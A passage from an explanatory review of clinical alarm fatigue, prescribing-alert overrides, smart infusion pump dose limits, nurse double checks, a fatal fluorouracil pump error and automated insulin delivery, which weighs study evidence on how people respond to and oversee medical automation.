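| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

This looks like alert fatigue, although the raw ward figures are mixed. The median response was slightly faster in the group with the most alarms (8.3 minutes) than in the group with the fewest (9.8 minutes), but the slowest responses were much slower. A quarter of alarms in the group with the most went unanswered for almost an hour or longer, compared with about 18 minutes or longer in the group with the fewest. The sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were.

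The team's next study had 38 nurses and 100 patients, enough to consider several factors at once. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. The number of useless alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time, but other factors did.

| Factor | Faster response | Slower response |
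|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 minutes | Other: 10.4 minutes |
| Nurse's patients | One: 3.5 minutes | More than two: 10.6 minutes |
| Earlier alarms that needed action | Yes: 5.5 minutes | No: 10.7 minutes |
| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 minutes | A year or more: 8.8 minutes |
| Family in the room | No: 6.3 minutes | Yes: 11.7 minutes |

The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, adds that nurses reached the alarms that needed action in under a minute on average. Bonafide interprets this as skill in predicting which alarms matter. That may be right, but 50 alarms is a small number, and response time could affect which alarms were counted as needing action, because a problem may go away before a slower nurse arrives.

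### Doctors override most prescribing alerts

Prescribing software typically warns a doctor that a new drug interacts with another one, or that the patient is allergic to it. Doctors override most of these alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of interaction alerts and found an override rate of 79.8%. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) reports that staff at one institution overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts they saw in 2023.

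Doctors may be right to override a warning, so a high override rate alone does not show that they ignore good ones. The software may flag a combination of drugs that the patient has taken safely for years, or one that the doctor is about to stop. Reviewers separate good overrides from bad ones by comparing a sample with guidelines and the patient's records. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides.

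| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The ranges are wide partly because hospitals use different software and reviewers apply different criteria. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons doctors gave, and some reviewers accepted it as appropriate. Doctors who chose it may have planned to watch the patient or just clicked the quickest option.

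Two studies show that the override rate is a poor measure of how often doctors wrongly dismiss alerts. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), doctors overrode 60% of drug interaction alerts, and reviewers judged 68% of a sample of overrides appropriate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 78% of kidney alerts, but only 29% of the sampled overrides were appropriate. If the sampled overrides were typical, doctors wrongly dismissed about 19% of all interaction alerts and 55% of all kidney alerts. Both estimates are rough because the samples leaned towards doctors who overrode often.

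Inappropriate overrides seem to harm patients. The review by Poly and colleagues included five studies that looked at injuries from drugs, and all five reported more injuries after inappropriate overrides.

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a working definition of alert fatigue. It suggests measuring fatigue as a significant, lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. By this standard, a constant override rate of 95% is not evidence of fatigue, because doctors may have judged the alerts useless from the start.

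### Desensitised, sceptical or busy?

There are three main explanations for slow or missing responses, and they suggest different remedies.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Desensitisation | People respond less to a warning the longer they have known it, even if it is usually right | Retire old warnings or change how they look |
| Response matched to reliability | People respond quickly to warnings that are usually right and slowly to the rest | Make warnings more accurate |
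| Workload | People respond less when they have more to do, whatever the warning | Add staff or remove tasks |

A drop in response after many false alarms fits all three explanations, because a patient whose monitor keeps sounding also makes the nurse busier. The larger video study distinguishes them better. Nurses responded to lethal rhythm alarms about nine times as fast as to other alarms, and they were faster if the same patient had already had an alarm that needed action. Both results suggest that nurses respond faster when an alarm is more likely to matter. Nurses caring for one patient were three times as fast as those caring for more than two, so workload probably affects response too.

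That study gives less support to desensitisation, because the number of recent useless alarms had no effect on how fast nurses responded. But two hours may be too short to detect it. Nurses in their first year responded twice as fast as the others. The more experienced nurses may have become desensitised over several years, or they may equally have learned which alarms can wait.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested explanations for alert fatigue using records from 112 primary care clinicians, including 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same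 patient. The number of patients or visits a year made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although desensitisation would predict a decline.

These findings are not decisive either. Visits per year do not measure how rushed a doctor was when a particular reminder appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. That alert may have become less useful once doctors had considered most of their eligible patients.

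Doctors who receive more alerts may override more of them for a reason unrelated to fatigue. In the kidney study, doctors with more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among the rest. A doctor who overrides an alert and keeps prescribing the drug may see the same alert at the next prescription, so overriding could cause some of the extra alerts.

Some of the clearest evidence that doctors use judgement when responding to alerts comes from alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports that doctors accepted 63% of these alerts overall, but only 40% if the patient had taken such a painkiller before, compared with 96% if not. General alert fatigue would not produce such a large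 difference. The doctors apparently considered whether the patient had already tolerated the drug, although a painkiller can still cause bleeding in a patient who has previously tolerated it.

Overall, the evidence favours the explanation that people respond to alarms according to how reliable they are, with workload also affecting response at the bedside. This is partly reassuring, because people can still respond to a warning they have reason to believe. But a nurse who correctly expects 95% of one type of alarm to be false will be slow to reach a patient whose alarm is real.

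### Too many warnings and too few failures

A sensitive alarm encourages both alert fatigue, which comes from too many warnings, and complacency, which comes from too few failures. In the first example above, ten out of eleven alarms were false, but the monitor missed only one real event in the 8,911 checks at which it was silent. A nurse who learns from this experience will respond slowly to alarms and rarely check the patient when the monitor is silent.

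The blood pressure pump could cause both alarm fatigue and complacency during one shift. Its alarm sounds whenever the patient bends an arm and briefly blocks the line, so the nurse silences it without much thought. The same nurse may also have stopped checking the doses and could therefore miss a misplaced transducer that sets off no alarm. More alarms would worsen the fatigue without necessarily reducing the complacency. Alarms can also make people stop using the automatic mode, as some users of automatic insulin delivery do.

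### Reducing the number of alarms

Every way of reducing alarms risks missing real events, but the reduction can still be worthwhile if staff respond better to the remaining alarms. Suppose a hospital changes an alarm limit so that sensitivity falls from 99% to 90% and specificity rises from 90% to 99%. In 10,000 checks that include 100 real events, alarms fall from 1,089 to 189 and missed events rise from one to ten. If nurses responded promptly to half the alarms before the change and to 90% afterwards, they would reach 81 real events promptly instead of about 50. But if they were already responding to nearly all the serious alarms within a minute, the hospital would be quieter but miss nine more events.

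**Individual limits.** One patient in the month-long study had a persistent irregular heartbeat and a heart rate of about 130 to 135 beats per minute, just above the default limit of 130. The monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the irregular heartbeat alarm into a silent message. This would probably have removed most of the alarms, though nobody tested it on this patient. With the higher limit, a rise to 145 caused by bleeding or infection would not sound an alarm.

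**Delays.** Many alarms end by themselves. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that 94% of the oxygen alarms in a unit for newborn babies were low priority, and two-thirds of those resolved without anyone silencing them. A retrospective analysis cited by Drew and colleagues estimated that waiting 15 seconds instead of 5 before sounding could remove 70% of alarms, but it did not examine patient outcomes.

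Drew and colleagues calculated how a delay would affect alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially lethal rhythm. They excluded one patient whose implanted device kept correcting the rhythm, which left 168 true alarms. Waiting 10 seconds would have reduced these to 25. Waiting 30 seconds would have left 12, all of them for life-threatening episodes, and each alarm would have sounded half a minute later.

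**Removing low-value warnings.** The same hospital silenced its alarm for a heart rhythm that guidelines say needs no treatment in hospital. The alarm had sounded 4,361 times in the month, never with an accompanying emergency call for a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The change appears safe, but it removes only about 1% of audible alarms, so the hospital would need many such changes to make a noticeable difference.

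Another hospital had the opposite experience when it switched from prescribing software it had tailored over the years to a commercial system. In *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) found that alerts and overrides were both much more frequent in the new system. They reviewed 43 overrides of alerts about drugs that should not be combined and found no injuries. With so few cases, the true rate of injury could still be as high as about 7%.

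Software could also leave out repeated alerts. In Ancker and colleagues' data, almost a third of the drug alerts had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year. The software would need to show an alert again if something relevant changed, such as the patient's kidney function.

Hospitals can rank alerts by severity and interrupt doctors only for the serious ones. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital with three tiers. The system stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts, 54.2% of those that triggered warnings and 1% of those that triggered reminders, so moving an alert to the lowest tier has almost the same effect as deleting it. The differences partly reflect how much choice each tier leaves the doctor, so they aren't evidence that tiering made doctors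 more attentive.

Teaching nurses to manage alarms seems to help a little. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that the share of alarms that received an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, still less than half, after nurses were given a manual.

### Machine-learning filters

Researchers have recently trained software to recognise false alarms from patterns in a patient's signals. The results look less impressive when one counts the true alarms the software would also hide.

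*Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model* (2026) describes a neural network that classifies ventricular tachycardia alarms using the heart's electrical trace, blood pressure and a light-based pulse sensor. The network correctly rejected 85.6% of false alarms, and its overall accuracy was 83.2%. Since 28.6% of the alarms were true, its sensitivity works out to about 77%. Among 1,000 alarms, it would remove about 611 of the 714 false ones, but also about 65 of the 286 true ones. Many of the episodes missed this way would be too short to need treatment, but some might be cardiac arrests. Delaying alarms by 10 seconds removes brief episodes more predictably than the network does.

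A different approach is to forecast a patient's vital signs. An ordinary alarm limit applies to one vital sign at a time, but several small changes together can strongly suggest that a patient is getting worse. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* (2026) argues that models which forecast such trends could substantially reduce false alarms. A hospital would still need to know how many real events the forecasts missed. A sensitivity of 90%, for example, would mean missing 10 of every 100, which would be hard to justify in a monitor meant to detect emergencies.

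Filters for implanted heart monitors hide fewer true events than the ventricular tachycardia filter would. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* (2026) cites manufacturers' filters that removed 41.6% to 72.6% of false alerts and kept 95.6% to 99.4% of true episodes of rapid rhythms in the heart's upper chambers. Missing a true event is also less serious than in intensive care, because staff review these recordings remotely and a patient who has one such episode often has another.

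Researchers usually train intensive care alarm filters to tell correct alarms from false ones, but many correct alarms also need no action. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) notes that no public dataset records whether an alarm led to treatment. A filter that removed every false alarm would still have left most of the useless heart rate alarms in the children's intensive care unit.

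Software that filters out false alarms also works autonomously. In the implanted monitors described in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (2025), clinicians do not see the episodes that the software labels false, so they can't catch any real ones it mislabels. A hospital could measure the filter's errors by reviewing a random sample of the hidden episodes.

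### Whether patients benefit

Most of these studies counted alarms, overrides or hours of work. O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, of which only five assessed clinical outcomes. The study of implanted monitors covered 140 clinics, but its main outcomes were unnecessary alerts, workload and staffing costs. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (2026) finds only limited evidence from prospective use that patients have fewer complications or deaths with AI monitoring.

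It is unclear whether ordinary drug interaction alerts prevent much harm, even when doctors see them. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds that doctors changed a prescription. The odds of a harmful interaction were 14% lower with alerts, but the data are compatible with anything from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. Deaths were rare with and without alerts, and the difference could be due to chance.

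A hospital could therefore probably remove many interaction alerts without much harm to patients, but the pooled result doesn't show which ones. The hospital would have to review its own overrides by alert type and keep the types that are often followed by injuries when clinicians override them.

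## Infusion pumps: dose limits, overrides and double checks

With most hospital infusion pumps, a nurse enters the dose and the pump's software compares it with stored limits, but does not suggest a dose itself. For dangerous drugs, many hospitals also have a second nurse check the first nurse's work. Pumps log every warning and every response, so researchers have millions of examples to count, but the logs rarely show whether the dose the nurse first entered was wrong.

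### Programming a smart pump

A "smart" pump contains a drug library, the hospital's own list of drugs, concentrations and dose limits. Suppose a doctor orders norepinephrine at 10 micrograms a minute, and the pharmacy sends a 250 mL bag containing 4 mg, or 16 micrograms per mL. The nurse selects norepinephrine at that concentration in the library and enters the dose. The pump calculates the flow rate, 10 × 60 ÷ 16 = 37.5 mL an hour, and compares the dose with the limits before starting the infusion.

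The nurse can override a soft limit by confirming the dose, but not a hard limit. If the hospital has set a soft limit of 30 micrograms a minute and a hard limit of 60, the pump responds like this:

| Nurse enters | Pump's response | Nurse's options |
|---|---|---|
| 10, as ordered | No warning | Start |
| 19, by mistake | No warning | Start |
| 40 | Soft-limit warning | Override, reprogram or cancel |
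| 100 | Hard-limit block | Reprogram or cancel |

The mistaken 19 is the hardest to catch. It nearly doubles the dose, but some patients need 19, so a fixed limit can't rule it out. Some pumps therefore also warn when a nurse changes a running infusion by more than a set percentage in one step. Going from 10 to 19 could trigger that warning, but so could many deliberate increases.

The limits also depend on the bag containing what the nurse selected. If the pharmacy put 8 mg in the bag instead of 4 mg, the patient gets 20 micrograms a minute while the screen shows 10, which is well within both limits.

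### Ways around the library

Smart pumps also have a basic mode, in which the nurse types a flow rate without choosing a drug, so the pump has no dose limits to apply. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 63*, a warning from the body that accredits many US hospitals, gives the example of a health worker on a busy floor who enters a wrong rate this way and seriously injures a patient.

How often nurses use basic mode varies widely. Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, found that nurses in an American intensive care unit for newborns used it for 13% of infusion starts. Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, found that it accounted for 34% of infusions in five Colombian units during the first year of monitoring. The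 nurses in the newborn unit used basic mode because the library lacked many of their intravenous fluids. Adding those fluids would probably help more than telling the nurses to follow the rules.

Nurses can also use basic mode to get past a hard limit. If the pump blocks a dose, the nurse can cancel, start again outside the library and enter the flow rate that gives the same dose. The log would then show a blocked overdose, followed by an apparently unrelated infusion with no drug name.

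### What the limits have caught

In the best-known controlled trial, *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps*, Rothschild and colleagues (2005) compared periods with the dose-checking software on and off, and found no measurable effect on serious medication errors. Nurses often bypassed the drug library, so the trial tested the software as they used it and can't show what the limits would achieve if every infusion went through them.

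A before-and-after study in Australia had a better result. *Making Healthcare Safer III*, a review for the US government, reports that errors in giving medicines fell from 16.6% to 8.1% after pharmacists began annotating the medication charts, and then to 3.9% after the hospital adopted smart pumps (Hall, Shoemaker-Hunt and Hoffman, 2020). Other changes over the same years may have contributed.

*A review of human factors and infusion pumps* (2025) cites a study that found errors in as many as 60% of infusions, but most of these were not wrong doses. In the multi-hospital study by Schnock and colleagues that Hall and colleagues describe, the most frequent errors were violations of the rules for labelling and for changing the tubing. In a study of 16 English hospital trusts, 47.9% of infusions had a procedural or documentation error, most often a labelling one. Dose limits can't prevent labelling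 errors, so these figures are not evidence that the limits failed.

Melton and colleagues examined about 370,000 infusion starts over three years. The pumps blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, or about one in every 2,000 starts that used the drug library. The largest entry was 29 times the maximum, and for several high-risk drugs, including fentanyl, morphine and insulin, nurses entered 5 to 24 times the maximum. The causes included misplaced decimal points and confusion between two drugs running at once.

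But not all 160 were mistakes. The researchers reviewed 20 and found that five came from nurses running the pump fast to fill the tubing, which otherwise took an hour. If those 20 were typical, the limits stopped about 120 real errors. That is still a lot for one unit, and a baby given ten times the intended dose of morphine could stop breathing.

A very large blocked dose can be less dangerous than it looks. In Colombia, the hard limit for norepinephrine was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and someone entered 280. For a 70 kg patient, that would be almost five of the bags in the example above every minute. Infusion pumps can't run nearly that fast, so the patient would not have received that dose even without the limit. An entry of 8 would be more dangerous, because a pump could deliver it.

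### Soft limits ask and hard limits refuse

A soft limit requires the nurse to confirm the dose, so it prevents an error only if the nurse reconsiders. A hard limit blocks the dose whether or not the nurse is paying attention. *Benefits and Risks of Using Smart Pumps to Reduce Medication Error Rates* (Ohashi, Dalleur and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 22 studies and concluded that hard limits accounted for most of the intercepted errors, while frequent overrides made soft limits less effective.

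The largest recent count agrees. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions from 90 institutions. All the authors work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer, and the data come from 2014 to 2020, so they may not describe current pumps. About 96% of the infusions used the library. The totals work out as follows for every 1,000 of those:

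| Type of warning | Warnings | Infusion went ahead unchanged | Nurse reprogrammed or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Soft limit | 95 | 89 | 6 |
| Large change in rate | 195 | 191 | 4 |

On average, staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit warnings and 97.8% of rate-change warnings. Hard limits produced only 7% of the warnings but 68% of what Souza and colleagues call "good catches". That share is high partly because they counted every hard-limit block as a good catch. They also could not tell whether the original entry would have harmed anyone.

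Nurses in the newborn unit overrode warnings about exceeding a soft maximum somewhat less often, in 79% of cases, and reprogrammed or cancelled the other 2,093 infusions. Melton and colleagues consider these infusions more likely to be real errors than the hard-limit blocks, since a nurse who was sure of the dose could have overridden the warning.

Soft limits can be useful even with a 93% override rate. If each warning takes five seconds to dismiss, the 95 soft-limit warnings per 1,000 infusions take about eight minutes, and they lead to six changes. That time is well spent if even one of those changes prevents harm to a patient. Alert fatigue is probably a bigger drawback than the lost time.

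Not every limit should be hard, because some patients need unusual doses. In one month, a single patient in the newborn unit accounted for 75% of all the alerts, mostly for a sedative and an opioid. The researchers found that such clusters often came from babies at the end of life, whose doctors had greatly increased their pain relief. A hard limit at the same level would have stopped nurses from giving the prescribed dose, or led them to switch to basic mode, where no limits apply.

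Hospitals therefore set hard limits far above ordinary doses, or leave them out. In the newborn unit's library, 40% of the drugs and fluids had no hard maximum. Hard limits set this high can reliably stop a tenfold error, but a double dose usually triggers only a soft warning or none.

Limits that are too tight also cause problems. The Colombian units recorded 5,589 hard-limit blocks in 23,609 library infusions, or about 24 per 100, roughly ten times the average rate in the Baxter data. It seems more likely that many of the limits in a new library did not fit the patients, or that nurses tried several times to enter the same dose, than that these nurses made far more mistakes. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues describe the blocks as preventing dosing errors, but a count of blocks alone can't establish that.

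### The second nurse

In a double check, two people verify the same information before a patient gets a drug. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing the first nurse's result. For the norepinephrine pump, the second nurse reads the order and the bag, calculates 37.5 mL an hour, and only then looks at the screen. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "I've got 37.5, can you check it?" The second nurse is then more likely to look for reasons why 37.5 is right.

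If two nurses each miss 20% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 4%. If the second nurse always accepts the first one's answer, they will still miss 20%. Most real double checks probably fall between these two cases.

The evidence that double checks work is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no significant difference, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. Across the studies of adults, nurses double-checked between 52% and 97% of doses.

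The one good study with a positive result observed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital. The odds of an error were 56% lower when two nurses had checked the dose. However, the checks were not randomly assigned, so the double-checked doses may have differed in other ways.

The other good comparison was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, in which the researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. When hospital policy required only one nurse to check, 9% of pairs noticed the wrong dose and 54% noticed the wrong drug. When it required two, all of them noticed the wrong drug but only 33% noticed the wrong dose, even though they knew they were in an experiment. Pairs noticed both errors more often in independent checks than in primed ones. The difference in noticing the wrong dose could be chance, since it was seven pairs with two required checkers against two pairs with one. The drugs also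 differed between the groups, and nurses may be more careful with insulin, the one that needed two checkers.

In a larger study of real checks, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. According to the abstract in IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors full text*, the nurses nearly always did the required double checks but rarely did them independently. Primed (non-independent) checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a single check. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

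However, errors were rarer and less serious when nurses double-checked a dose without being required to, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, a summary of the same study. Nurses who ask for an optional check may be more careful, or they may ask because something looks odd, which gives the second nurse a specific question to answer.

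Routine double checks can take a lot of time for each error they prevent. Koyama and colleagues reviewed an Australian trial of 129,234 mostly low-risk doses, in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. By a rough calculation, preventing one error would take about 125 hours if each double check took as long as in the children's hospital. Only about 1% to 4% of medication errors cause harm. The trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports and probably missed many errors, so the true time per prevented error could be much lower. Even so, the time would be hard to justify for a low-risk drug such as a laxative.

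For high-risk drugs, one prevented death could justify thousands of checks. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively. That seems reasonable only if the checks are independent and complete. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation about giving opioids, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check.

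Nurses can do a double check and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong.

### The fluorouracil death

In the summer of 2006, a 43-year-old woman died after a Canadian cancer centre gave her four days' worth of chemotherapy in about four hours. Two nurses had checked the pump, and ISMP Canada's *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) reconstructs how their checks confirmed the wrong infusion rate.

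The doctor had ordered 5,250 mg of fluorouracil over four days, through a portable pump that the patient would take home. The order did not give a flow rate, so the nurse had to calculate it from the dose and the concentration in the bag, 45.57 mg per mL:

5,250 ÷ 4 days ÷ 24 hours ÷ 45.57 = 1.2 mL an hour

The nurse left out the division by 24 and got 28.8 mL an hour. The nurse was new to the unit, had never given a four-day fluorouracil infusion before, and was responsible for several other patients. That rate was normal for other infusions there, so it did not look suspicious.

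The nurse then compared the answer with the pharmacy's label and found 28.8 on it. But that figure was in mL per 24 hours, and the correct hourly rate, 1.2, followed in brackets. Anyone who forgets to divide by 24 gets the daily volume, so they would always find their wrong answer on the label.

A second nurse came to check on the way to another task, could not find a calculator, worked it out mentally and on paper, and also approved 28.8. ISMP Canada does not say where the second calculation went wrong, but concludes that the check was not truly independent. The second nurse may have had little reason to doubt 28.8, because it was on both the label and the pump.

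| Check | What it compared | Why it agreed |
|---|---|---|
| First nurse against the label | 28.8 with 28.8 | The label's number was per day, not per hour |
| Second nurse's calculation | A sum on paper with the pump's setting | Not known; the check was not truly independent |
| Both nurses' signatures | The total dose with the order | The total of 5,250 mg was correct, and the record had no space for the rate |
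| Pump's review screen | The settings with what the nurse had typed | The pump had no dose limits and did not show how long the infusion would last |

None of these checks covered how long the bag would last. It held about 130 mL, so at 28.8 mL an hour it would be empty in four and a half hours. The patient knew the drug was supposed to last four days, so she might have caught the error herself if the pump had displayed the time remaining. She heard the pump beep that evening and found the bag empty. There was no antidote, and she died three weeks later.

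One earlier check had worked. A pharmacist had also made a calculation error when first reviewing the order, and a pharmacy technician noticed it because the computer had calculated a different volume of drug for the bag. The computer's calculation did not use the pharmacist's answer.

The investigators tested the same pump and label at another cancer clinic to find out whether other nurses would make the same mistake. Three of the five test runs included a wrong entry. One nurse set the pump to 28.8 mL an hour and confirmed the rate when an assistant, playing the second nurse, asked whether it was right. An assessor then asked whether that rate made sense for 130 mL over four days, and the nurse said yes. The sample is tiny, but the results make it hard to blame the death on one careless person.

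### Changing the label, the check and the pump

The cancer centre immediately removed the per-24-hour figure from its labels. It also kept patients at the clinic for an hour after starting a portable pump, so that a nurse could check the settings a third time. By the time of that check, the patient in this case would already have received a quarter of the drug, a full day's dose in one hour. She would still have had a much better chance of surviving than after receiving all four days' worth.

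The cancer board went further and chose elastomeric pumps for fluorouracil until portable smart pumps became available (Dobish, Greenall and Hyland, 2007, *Important Findings from an In-depth Analysis of a Medication Incident*). An elastomeric pump is a balloon that squeezes the drug out at a rate set by the manufacturer. It needs no programming, so a user cannot enter a wrong rate such as 28.8.

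Staff still have to choose the right elastomeric pump. ISMP Canada found seven earlier deaths from similar fluorouracil overdoses. In one, a patient received a four-day dose in two hours because staff put the drug in an elastomeric pump that ran at 175 mL an hour instead of 2 mL an hour. In another, someone programmed an electronic pump at 83.3 mL an hour when the order was for 83.3 mg an hour. A second nurse who compared only the numbers would have missed the error because they matched.

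A smart pump with a hard limit on the hourly dose could have stopped the 2006 error. The pump used that day delivered about 1,300 mg an hour instead of about 55, a difference large enough that even a generous limit would have caught it. In basic mode, which doesn't apply dose limits, a smart pump would also have accepted the rate of 28.8 mL an hour.

### Programming the pump from the order

Hospitals can also use order-to-pump programming, so that nurses don't have to calculate the settings or enter them by hand. The nurse scans the patient's wristband, the bag and the pump. The hospital's computer matches them to the electronic order and sends the drug, dose and rate to the pump. The nurse still has to review the settings and press start before the infusion begins.

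*Evaluating the Impact of Smart Infusion Pump Interoperability on Reducing Medication Administration Errors* (Borrelli, Lucaci and colleagues, 2025), a review, found only three studies that compared errors before and after hospitals connected their pumps. All six authors are employees or shareholders of Becton, Dickinson and Company, which makes infusion pumps.

| Setting | Infusions before and after | Share with errors before | Share with errors after |
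|---|---|---|---|
| Three hospitals in San Diego | 350 and 367 | 41.1% | 32.4% |
| Two children's hospitals in Louisville | 143,997 and 165,342 | 0.027% | 0.018% |
| One Australian intensive care unit | 1,727 and 1,505 | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Errors fell in all three studies, by 21% to 91%. But the starting rates differ more than a thousandfold, which must be due more to how the researchers defined and found errors than to how good the nurses were. None had a comparison group or measured injuries. The Louisville study also compared early 2020, when the pandemic began, with early 2022.

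The most useful result may be from San Diego, where the error rate for infusions of high-risk drugs fell from 12.8% to 6.8%. In Louisville, errors that staff caught before they reached a patient fell from 197 to 20. Nurses may have made fewer errors or caught fewer of them. The first explanation is more likely because errors that reached patients also fell, from 39 to 29.

Automatic programming works well against some errors and does nothing about others.

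| Error | Effect of order-to-pump programming |
|---|---|
| Nurse leaves out a step in the calculation | Removed, because the nurse no longer calculates |
| Nurse types 100 instead of 10, or uses the wrong unit | Removed, unless the nurse edits the settings |
| Nurse runs the drug outside the library | Less common, because the order selects the drug |
| Bag belongs to another patient | Caught, if the nurse scans both the bag and the wristband |
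| Doctor orders the wrong dose | Passed on to the pump |
| Bag contains a different amount of drug from its label | Passed on |
| Patient has deteriorated since the doctor wrote the order | Passed on |

The nurse has to catch the errors in the last three rows at confirmation. Automation may make that harder, because a nurse who no longer calculates the rate has less reason to think about the dose. The dose limits still apply, but a plausible wrong order will usually fall within them. None of the three studies measured how many wrong orders nurses noticed before and after the change.

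Connecting systems can also change which errors occur without reducing the total. After a children's intensive care unit linked its electronic orders to the pharmacy system, Hall and colleagues found that drugs running without an order fell from 60% to 4% of the mismatches between orders and pumps. However, omitted drugs and dosage errors increased, and the overall rate of mismatches did not change significantly. Koyama and colleagues note that workarounds often undermine bar-code systems. For example, a nurse might scan a spare copy of a wristband at the desk without checking which patient is in the bed.

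Even so, I expect most hospitals to gain from the change, because people often make mistakes in bedside arithmetic and typing, and a computer does both better.

 By 2020, about 88% of US hospitals had smart pumps, but only about 9% to 15% had connected them to their electronic records.

The confirmation screen could also prompt the nurse for something the computer can't supply. Copying the rate from the order only repeats a check the system has already done. Before pressing start, the nurse could instead check the patient's current blood pressure, follow the tubing from the bag to the correct vein, or judge whether the time the bag will last makes sense.

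## Devices that adjust treatment themselves: insulin, fluids, ventilation, anaesthesia and defibrillation

Most infusion pumps check a dose that a nurse has chosen. Other devices choose the treatment themselves, such as how much insulin to give, when to give fluid, or whether to shock a heart. For several of these tasks, there are both consultative devices, which need a person's approval, and autonomous ones, so it should be possible to measure what approval adds. But most trials have compared a device with people working by hand, and hardly any have compared the two types of device with each other.

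### An insulin loop, step by step

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, while too much causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to confusion, seizures and death within hours. Most trials measure time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

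An automatic insulin pump works roughly like this:

1. **Entry.** The pump needs a working sensor, some information about the user's normal insulin needs, and a record of recent doses. Insulin acts for several hours, so a pump with no record of an injection at eight o'clock might give a second dose at nine.
2. **Sensing.** A thin filament under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. It measures the fluid between the cells, where glucose lags a little behind the blood.
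3. **Calculation.** The algorithm compares the reading, or a forecast based on it, with the target. It allows for insulin that the pump has delivered but that has not yet taken effect.
4. **Delivery.** The pump raises or lowers the flow of insulin within fixed limits, and the cycle repeats.
5. **Exit.** The pump leaves automatic mode if the sensor fails, or if it can't bring the glucose under control.
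6. **Fallback.** The pump typically returns to a background rate that the user or doctor programmed earlier, and the user takes over the rest.

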